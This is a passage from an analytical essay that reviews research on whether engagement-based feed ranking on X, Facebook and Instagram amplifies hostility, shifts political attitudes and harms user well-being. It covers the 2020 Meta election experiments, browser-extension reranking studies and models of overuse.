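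*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should promote and found that the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement-ranked order. Engagement may still carry information about what people value, because the test re-ranked only posts the platform had already selected, and selection hides correlations. If scores follow a bell curve, predicted engagement varies less than a third as much among the top 1 percent of candidates as in the whole pool, and a correlation of 0.3 in the pool would shrink to about 0.1 among the posts on the screen. For the same reason, a ranking may favour hostile posts even if hostility and engagement appear unrelated within the feed.

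Even if the objection were entirely correct, it would only rule out a proxy failure. Any effect of the extra hostility on readers' politics, or on the people they argue with, would still be a side effect. People also tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so the objection is wrong to treat the list of followed accounts as the user's own free choice. Over the years, some of the algorithm's selection becomes part of the chronological baseline, which makes the measured difference too small.

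### Accounts the user never followed

Another objection is harder to answer from the 2023 audit. Only the ranked feed included posts by strangers, which may be more hostile than posts by friends.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the ranked tweets came from accounts the reader didn't follow, and that tweets from followed accounts were no more hostile than in the chronological feed. Then 14.7 percent of the strangers' tweets would need to be hostile to bring the average up to 11.6 percent, which is quite possible. The researchers have released their data, so it should be possible to split the result by whether the reader followed the author. That would not fully separate the two explanations, because the feed also selects strangers' posts by predicted engagement, but from a larger pool.

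For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a browser extension to collect each person's ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed. They counted a post as amplified only if it came from an account the person followed and the algorithm was more likely to promote it than other posts from those accounts. Any pattern they found therefore has to come from how the algorithm selects among followed accounts' posts, not from posts by strangers.

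This study measured values rather than hostility. Participants filled in a standard psychological survey of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The algorithm was most likely to promote posts about conforming to rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It was less likely to promote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature.

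For each person, the team then correlated the importance of the survey's 19 values with how strongly posts from followed accounts expressed them, and with how strongly the algorithm amplified them. The average correlation with the posts was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation with the algorithm's amplification was −0.15. This negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

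So the presence of strangers can't explain the result for values. It might still explain the result for hostility, since posts about either tradition or caring can be friendly or vicious.

### Why a rare action can steer the feed

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, so likes and reposts didn't explain the mismatch. The correlations for likes were 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and those for reposts were higher still. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue, and that the algorithm treats their replies as a sign of interest and shows them more posts to argue with.

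Replies made up 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that maximum weight, replies would account for about two thirds of the average score if every other action counted the same as a like. Under the same assumption, they would account for about two fifths with the weights X released in August 2026, which count a reply ten times as heavily as a like.

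The selection formula shows how much this can matter. When the score adds up several predictions, its correlation with hostility is a weighted sum of the correlations for each one:

ρ = Σ (wₖ × σₖ / σ) × ρₖ

Here wₖ is the weight on action k, σₖ is the standard deviation of its predicted probability across posts, σ is the standard deviation of the total score, and ρₖ is the correlation between that predicted probability and hostility. Suppose hostility has a correlation of −0.1 with predicted likes and 0.3 with predicted replies, the two predictions are uncorrelated, and the weights make each contribute equally to the variation in the score. The score's correlation with hostility is then 0.14, and a feed of the top-scoring 1 percent of posts is on average 0.38 sd more hostile than the pool. Cutting the reply weight to a fifth changes the correlation to −0.04 and makes the feed about 0.10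 sd *less* hostile than the pool. These correlations are invented, but they show that a single weight can determine both the direction and the size of the side effect.

The evidence for the reply mechanism on X is thinner than some accounts suggest. In its article for The Conversation, which Stuff reposted, the team calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but its paper leaves causal testing of the mechanism to future work. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which 6.8 percent, or about 65, were replies. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data on likes and reposts contradict this.

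Another, simpler explanation for the party gap is that the algorithm may promote tradition and conformity to everyone, which would fit Democrats' values less well than Republicans', regardless of who replies to which posts. The team found that posts with high total engagement on X also tended to fit Republicans' values better, which is consistent with this explanation. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the study observational and said the gap could arise because there are more right-wing posts or because Democrats are more willing to reply to posts they dislike.

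The best support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait". He said X had since multiplied the reply prediction by fifteen for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Changing one term of the objective and then finding a large change in what people see would be close to an ideal test. But Bier gave no data, didn't define ragebait, and didn't say whether X had kept a comparison group.

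### What hostile posts do for engagement

All of these studies observe what ranking selects, so they can't show whether hostility itself draws people in or merely accompanies something else that does, such as breaking news. The selection formula applies in both cases, but the difference matters to a platform that wants to remove the hostility. If hostility only accompanies the news that draws people in, the platform could drop the hostile posts without losing engagement.

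Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding toxic posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension without telling them that it concerned toxicity. For six weeks after a two-week baseline, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed about 7 percent of the content the platforms served and cut the average toxicity of what users saw by 73 percent. The platforms' algorithms continued to serve these users as much toxic material as everyone else.

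People used the platforms less when the toxic posts were gone.

| Outcome per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 min (−9%) | no clear change | −0.6 min (−7%) |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

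The count of advertisements includes those the extension hid, so their removal doesn't explain the drop. Likes, posts and reposts showed no consistent change. Toxic posts seem to mainly affect private behaviour, such as scrolling and opening the comments, perhaps because people don't want to be seen endorsing them. A formula that rewarded only likes would pick up less of this effect than one that also counted viewing time.

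The last row of the table shows that users who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, although the extension never altered their own posts. Selection alone doesn't predict this effect. A feed that selects for hostility therefore also makes the pool of posts it selects from more hostile, even before professional content producers adjust to what the ranking rewards.

Hiding any 7 percent of posts might have reduced use, since the platforms had chosen them all for engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue against this, noting that a Facebook experiment which cut posts from like-minded sources left time spent unchanged, and that hiding toxic posts barely altered the mix of topics. A third group with 7 percent of posts hidden at random would have tested this better. But the researchers also ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which no platform had ranked the posts.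 Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18 percent relative increase.

Some of the field results are more solid than others. The combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, but when the team allowed for repeated observations of the same person, that drop was significant only at the 10 percent level, while the drop on Facebook alone remained significant at 5 percent. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and because the extension didn't work on phones, it hid only about 4 percent of everything they saw on Twitter and 3 percent on Facebook. A platform that hid toxic posts everywhere might see a larger drop, unless users who stay away because of the abuse came back.

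Such a platform would probably lose the time to its rivals. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes per day on 38 other social sites, mainly ones like Reddit, which offset most of the 2.3 minutes they cut from the three platforms. This gives each company a reason to keep material that all of them might prefer to do without.

It is less clear whether the users were better off. The final survey found no effect on their well-being or on what they would pay to keep the extension, but only about half of them answered it. In the survey experiment, people seemed to want more money to read more posts like a hateful one than to read more like a comparable neutral one, which suggests that they disliked the hateful post. Swearing alone did not raise the amount they wanted, and participants found a post with swearing *more* entertaining than the clean version. A filter that treats both hateful posts and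 swearing as toxic would remove some posts that people open against their better judgement and others that they enjoy.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) describes a platform funded by advertising, which profits from harmful posts whenever they make people stay longer. If the platform charged a subscription instead, the same posts would lower what users were willing to pay. That would remove the incentive if the platform's value to each user didn't depend on how many others used it, but on most social networks it does.

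## Whether feed ranking changes political attitudes

In the 2023 audit, Twitter's ranked feed contained more attacks on the other party than a chronological feed, and people felt worse about that party just after reading them. That feeling may have faded by the next day. To learn whether attitudes change for longer, researchers have to change people's feeds for days or months and survey them afterwards. The first large experiments of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes. Three later experiments, all of which included X, found small effects, though not on the same attitudes.

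### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with academics to run experiments on consenting users around the November 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta and registered their plans before the data were available. Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people each on Facebook and Instagram, and switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization over political issues. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, they saw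 about 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The switch did not detectably change their views on issues or their feelings about the two parties.

Another experiment removed most reshared posts for three months. As CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* summarises it, users saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but were no more or less polarized than the control group.

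The third experiment tested whether people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook ranked posts lower in half of these users' feeds if they came from friends, pages and groups that a classifier judged to share the user's politics. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what those users saw. The team measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations (sd) of zero. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, the team could rule out effects of 0.12 sd or more on any of the eight. None of 272 comparisons within subgroups was significant.

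An upper limit of 0.12 sd does not rule out effects of the size that later experiments found. In the unweighted sample, however, the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 sd, so the treatment probably had very little effect on the participants themselves.

Reducing like-minded content also barely changed how much hostility users saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of views, or by slightly more than one post a day. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median American user saw. Nyhan and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the null result, along with the difficulty of persuading anyone during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and they note that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

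Axios' headline *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) makes a broader claim than these experiments support. The experiments tested three feed changes over three months, on people who had already been using the ranked version.

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues raised another problem in a letter to *Science*. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that limited misinformation in the ranked feed, so the control group saw less of it than Facebook users normally would. The experiment arguably still measured the effect of losing the ranked feed of late 2020 correctly, because both randomised groups used Facebook during the same weeks. But a government can't assume that losing the ordinary ranked feed would have the same effect. The criticism is most serious for the finding on untrustworthy sources, since the emergency measures would have made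 the chronological feed look worse by comparison. It applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources, which compared two versions of the ranked feed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostility directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a revised version of which appeared in *Science* in 2025. In July and August 2024 they recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, then reordered their feeds with a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. The flagged posts made up 10.6 percent of the average feed.

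The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved flagged posts so far down the treatment group's feeds that this group saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted flagged posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure to flagged posts by 23 percent.

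Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On the day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, participants' anger and sadness changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey.

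Either result alone would be weak evidence, because both intervals come close to zero. Together they are much stronger evidence, because two results this large, each in the predicted direction, would occur about three times in 10,000 if neither treatment had an effect.

The size of the effect is less certain. The first experiment reduced hostile posts by about four times as much as the second increased them, yet the two effects were about equal. If the effect were proportional to the number of hostile posts, and 2.1 degrees were right for the first experiment, the second should have produced a change of about half a degree. Half a degree is within the second experiment's confidence interval, so its estimate of 2.5 degrees may be several times too large. Alternatively, seeing a few more attacks that suit one's politics may affect attitudes more than seeing many fewer.

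The study also excluded the 27 percent of otherwise eligible users whose feeds contained little politics. It ran during a heated campaign and didn't follow participants beyond the day after treatment. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement in the 2024 version. But according to ScienceBlog's report on the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Less time on X would fit the earlier experiment that hid toxic posts, in which people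 used Facebook less.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed reordered by researchers can't show what X's ranking does as a whole, because the researchers designed the new order themselves. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the platform's own settings. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

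Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76 percent) had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 (24 percent) the chronological one. The study therefore separately measures the effect of switching the algorithm off for ranked-feed users and on for chronological-feed users.

| Outcome, in sd | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
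| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

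A small sample doesn't explain the null result for switching the ranked feed off, since that group was three times as large as the group that switched it on. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations for the effect on overall opinion. If leaving the ranked feed reversed the effect of joining it, the estimate should have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval.

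Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists. Posts from conservative accounts would now be about 60 percent more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who leave the ranked feed still follow these accounts, so they continue to see much of what the algorithm introduced.

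This can explain why opinions don't move back, but it probably doesn't account for the whole shift. About 12 percent of people who switched to the ranked feed followed any conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't switch. If only those additional followers had changed their opinions, each would have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations to produce an average shift of 0.12. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, but much of the shift probably came from reading posts in the ranked feed. If so, opinions formed by reading those posts must also last at least some weeks after the posts are gone.

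The asymmetry could also arise because users must actively choose the chronological feed, and those who do may respond differently to what they read. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to either feed when they open an account, then switch half of each group a year later.

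### Five alternative rankings over six months

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues used their browser extension to test rankings intended to do some good on Facebook, Reddit and X. Two reordered posts and comments using classifiers for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. The "Challenging stereotypes" ranking replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as one about a Democratic politician rejecting reparations. "Diverse approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. "Add news" inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the user's interests.

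| Ranking | Polarization (sd) | User experience (sd) | Facebook, min/day | X, min/day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging, less toxicity | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |

Taken together, the rankings lowered the polarization index by 0.027 sd. The index combines the difference in warmth towards the two parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. The difference in warmth alone narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10 percent level. About half of the drop in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. Support for political violence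 and empathy for the other party did not change significantly. Participants knew no more about the news, even when the ranking showed them more of it.

It is unclear whether the effect depends on using X. Among people who hadn't used X at all in the weeks before treatment, the estimate was only −0.015 sd and not significant. But it remained at −0.027 sd when the team excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week.

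In the pooled estimates, people under the new rankings spent 0.32 more minutes per day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, changes of roughly 7 to 11 percent. These figures are almost identical to the paper's results for the two bridging rankings alone, so they may not represent all five rankings. A simple average of the five estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. Across the three platforms combined, use fell by about 0.19 minutes, or 2 percent, which was significant only at the 10 percent level.

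The team doesn't know why X was different. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had made its feed so infuriating that users found the alternatives a relief. If so, "diverse approval" should also have increased time on X, but it reduced it by half a minute.

Whatever the reason, the result is evidence that a platform can move away from engagement ranking without losing engagement. One ranking both reduced polarization and increased the use of X, although researchers outside the company built it without any of X's behavioural data. People on phones might react differently, and the extra minutes might not lead to more daily users, which matter more to the company.

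Stafford also notes that all five estimates for polarization were negative and concludes that the platforms' algorithms tend to be polarizing by default, so most alternatives would be better. That doesn't follow, because the organisers selected these alternatives for their expected benefits, and four of the five were meant to reduce polarization. Adding material that reduces polarization could improve even a feed that has no effect on it. Showing that the default is polarizing would require comparing it with alternatives that weren't designed with polarization in mind, which is closer to what the chronological experiments did.

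### Why the results differ

The results of the 2020 experiments and the later ones conflict less than they seem to. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, considers Piccardi's findings a direct challenge to the Meta study of chronological feeds. But the two teams changed different things. Piccardi's team altered only the posts most likely to polarize. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and any effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out.

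That study also changed many more posts than the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources did. Its participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile, and the treatment removed around 15 of those. In the Facebook experiment, treated users saw only about one fewer uncivil post a day. The two studies define hostility differently, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, makes the same distinction, observing that changes in ideological exposure often do little while changes in animosity have a measurable effect.

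The platforms also differ in how much politics users see. Politics made up about half of what X users saw in 2023 in either feed, compared with about 7 percent for the median Facebook user in 2020. Ranking slightly increased the share of political posts on X, whereas Facebook users saw more politics when ranking was removed. Removing the algorithm could therefore have opposite effects on the two platforms, even if a political post affects readers the same way on both.

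The studies also differ in what people had used before. Everyone in the Meta studies had already been using a ranked feed, often for years, so the chronological experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm off. The same test on X also found no effect. Any influence built up over those years might outlast three months without ranking. Gauthier and colleagues point out that studies in which people left Facebook did find political effects, including lower polarization in 2018, perhaps because leaving also removes the accounts people follow. However, Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between people who had joined Facebook recently and long-time users. This is weak evidence against a slow build-up, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

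The two experiments on X are harder to reconcile. Piccardi's team changed affective polarization in one week, but Gauthier's found no change in seven weeks. This may be partly because feelings about the parties are more stable than opinions about events in the news. Americans have had decades to decide what they think of Republicans, but in 2023 they were still forming views on the Trump investigations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi's participants did change how they felt about the other party.

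The size of the change in exposure to hostile posts may explain the rest. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, ranking raised the share of hostile tweets by 3.1 percentage points. Piccardi's first treatment lowered the share of hostile posts by about 9.7 points and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. If effects are proportional, X's ranking should make people about 0.7 degrees colder, which is 0.03 sd assuming a standard deviation of about 25 degrees. The p-value in Gauthier's study implies a confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 sd for its index of partisanship and polarization, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected.

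Piccardi's second treatment implies a larger effect. An increase of about 2.4 points made people 2.5 degrees colder, which implies that X's ranking should have an effect of about 0.13 sd. Gauthier's team would almost certainly have detected that. These calculations combine different years and definitions of hostility, but they suggest that the smaller estimate is more accurate and that ranking by itself has only a slight effect on affective polarization, which is consistent with the results of all four projects.

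### Does engagement explain the effects on X?

The shift in opinion on X is a side effect of the engagement objective only if it comes from choices that increase engagement. If X had instructed its system to favour conservative posts, the shift would be intended, or at least a foreseeable result of an aim unrelated to engagement. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when Gauthier's experiment began, though he didn't publicly endorse Trump until a year later.

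Some evidence supports the engagement explanation. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. The earlier study of Twitter's long-term holdout group also found that ranking favoured right-leaning politics, well before Musk bought the company. So ownership can't be the whole explanation, unless two managements with different politics happened to favour the same side. Musk's changes may still have added to the effect.

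The comparison of the feeds themselves is ambiguous. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 percent more common. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 percent of the feed. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half of their share, so the demotion of news doesn't look partisan. It still removed more liberal than conservative material, because people followed more liberal outlets. Either a rule against posts that lead users away from the site or an owner's dislike of the press could produce this pattern.

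To separate the explanations, researchers could take all the posts that competed for a place in a user's feed and fit the equation

score = a + b × (predicted engagement) + c × (conservative post)

where the last variable is 1 for conservative posts and 0 for others. If c is zero, conservative posts do well only because the system expects more engagement with them. If c is positive, they rank higher than their predicted engagement justifies, and something else in the system favours them, deliberately or not. The weights that X published in August 2026 aren't enough for this test, which also needs the predictions for each post, and they say little about the system of 2023.

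Even a value of zero would not fully rule out Musk's influence, because the model learns its predictions from the people who use X, and his decisions have affected who stays, who leaves and who posts. An experiment would be more informative. X could randomly give some users a feed ranked only by predicted engagement and compare their opinions with those of users on the normal feed and on a chronological one. Repeating Gauthier's study on a platform with a similar objective and a different owner would also help and would not need X's permission.

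Outside researchers produced the effects on affective polarization by rearranging feeds, so those effects don't show that ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking on X increases hostility mainly by showing people more politics, and the company could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement by favouring moderate political posts over hostile ones.

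### What a small effect means for millions of people

No individual user will notice a ranking change that lowers polarization by 0.03 sd, but across a large population it moves many people a little. If polarization follows a bell curve among 100 million users, the number more than 2 sd above the original average falls from about 2.28 million to 2.12 million, so about 160,000 people leave the most hostile group. A company can make such a change once, for everyone, and keep it in place. Other methods, such as conversations or videos about the other party, have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But these effects wear off, and somebody has to persuade each person to take part.

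Researchers often compare their results with the yearly trend in polarisation. The difference in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of growth. Quattrociocchi considers Piccardi's two degrees meaningful for the same reason. This comparison makes the effects sound large because the yearly trend is slow. The average difference in the Ranking Challenge was about 40 degrees, and the treatment removed less than 4 percent of it. Moreover, Piccardi measured only warmth towards the other party, while the trend is in the difference between the two.

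Small effects matter more if they accumulate. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding", but so far there is little sign of compounding. Piccardi's team found an effect of 2.1 degrees after one week, and the Ranking Challenge found 1.5 after several months. This isn't a fair comparison, because the Challenge's participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms with the extension active, while Piccardi's spent about 44 minutes a day on X. Still, if the effect had grown steadily every week, it should have been much larger by January.

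A change in affective polarization may not matter much, because it is a change in feeling, and some political scientists find little evidence that this feeling makes people more willing to support violence or break democratic norms. In the Ranking Challenge, affective polarization changed slightly, but support for violence didn't. The objection is weaker for Gauthier's results, since opinions about policy and criminal investigations are political in themselves. Switching on the algorithm moved some of these opinions by five percentage points or more, and smaller margins often decide elections. But the participants didn't change their party allegiance, and the experiment didn't measure votes.

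An average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average reduction of 0.03 sd could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one user in a hundred moved by 3 sd. The subgroup analyses have not found large effects on polarization concentrated in any subgroup, but they compare broad categories such as party, sex or age. They would miss a small group of unusually susceptible people who have none of those traits in common.

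The alternative rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 sd, but they also worsened users' reported experience of the platforms by 0.038 sd. Anyone who counts the small benefit across millions of users has to count the small harm in the same way. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity did better than the others, reducing polarization without a significant loss in user experience, so a platform that wanted to try one of the five would have reason to start there.

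## Whether feed ranking harms well-being

The claim that feeds are bad for their users can mean three things: people use feeds more than they want to, using them lowers people's mood, or using them causes clinical harm such as depression or eating disorders, especially in adolescents. The evidence for the first is good, the evidence for the second suggests a small effect, and the evidence for the third is thin.

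The claims about overuse and distress also differ in how they relate to the objective. Ranking formulas reward time directly, partly on the assumption that people spend time on what they value. If people regret much of that time, the objective is a poor measure of value, which is a proxy failure. But if a company only wants minutes to sell to advertisers, the objective works as intended. Distress is a side effect in either case, because no term in the formula refers to it. Overuse and distress can occur separately. For example, someone may feel worse after following a war closely but still, on reflection, want to follow it, and someone else may waste an hour on cooking videos without feeling distressed.

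### How maximising time can lower value

A platform can make its users worse off even if it only wants to please them, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may hope someone will take the bowl away.

In one model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. Viewing each post also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user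 could be doing. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it knows how the impulsive self will behave.

A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that the user would like to leave, but keeps scrolling until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts. This gives

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

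value per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self enjoys ten posts and gains 0.5 from each.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Posts per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
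| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe the number of posts but not their value. As it makes posts harder to resist, visits grow by half while their value to the user falls to zero. If it makes posts slightly harder still to resist, its most engaged user quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when the platform changes only how hard posts are to resist (p), the setting that maximises time always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

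Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform found content that kept the reflective self interested for fifteen posts instead of ten, without hooking the impulsive self, visits would again last fifteen posts but would be worth 7.5. Posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If raising p to 0.5 also raised v from 1.5 to 1.7, the value of a visit would rise from 5 to 6. The platform can't tell which of these cases it is in from the length of a visit alone.

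No user in the model is worse off for visiting, because the reflective self correctly predicts the whole visit and stays away if it isn't worthwhile. Real users predict less well, so they may keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off.

### Do people use feeds more than they want to?

The best measurement comes from a 2020 experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise in *Digital addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists looked for two components of addiction: habit formation, where using something now increases later use, and self-control problems, where people plan to cut down and then don't.

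To test for habit formation, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

Researchers tested for self-control problems by giving some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Someone with perfect self-control would not need it, but 89 percent of this group set limits, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16 percent) over twelve weeks. The group was also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps.

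Using these results in an economic model, the team estimated that people would use the apps 31 percent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This excess use varied widely, from under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The 31 percent depends on the model's assumptions, while the 16 percent is a direct measurement. Both figures include web browsers, which people also use for banking and work. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so simply adding such a tool to a phone would probably achieve less. But when the team reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimate of excess use rose.

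People can use a platform too much and still benefit a lot from it. Allcott and colleagues put the total cost of overuse to American users at about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single large platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

The experiment also didn't test how much of the overuse comes from ranking. The trials of chronological feeds show that ranking increases the time people spend, but not whether they regret the extra time. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a ranked or chronological feed and offering everyone the limit tool. If ranking causes overuse, people with the ranked feed should want to cut a larger share of their time.

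### What happens to mood when people leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, as reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,743 users what payment they would accept, then randomly split the 61 percent who would do it for less than $102 into a group paid $102 to deactivate and a control group. More than 90 percent of the paid group complied, and fewer than 2 percent of all participants missed the final survey.

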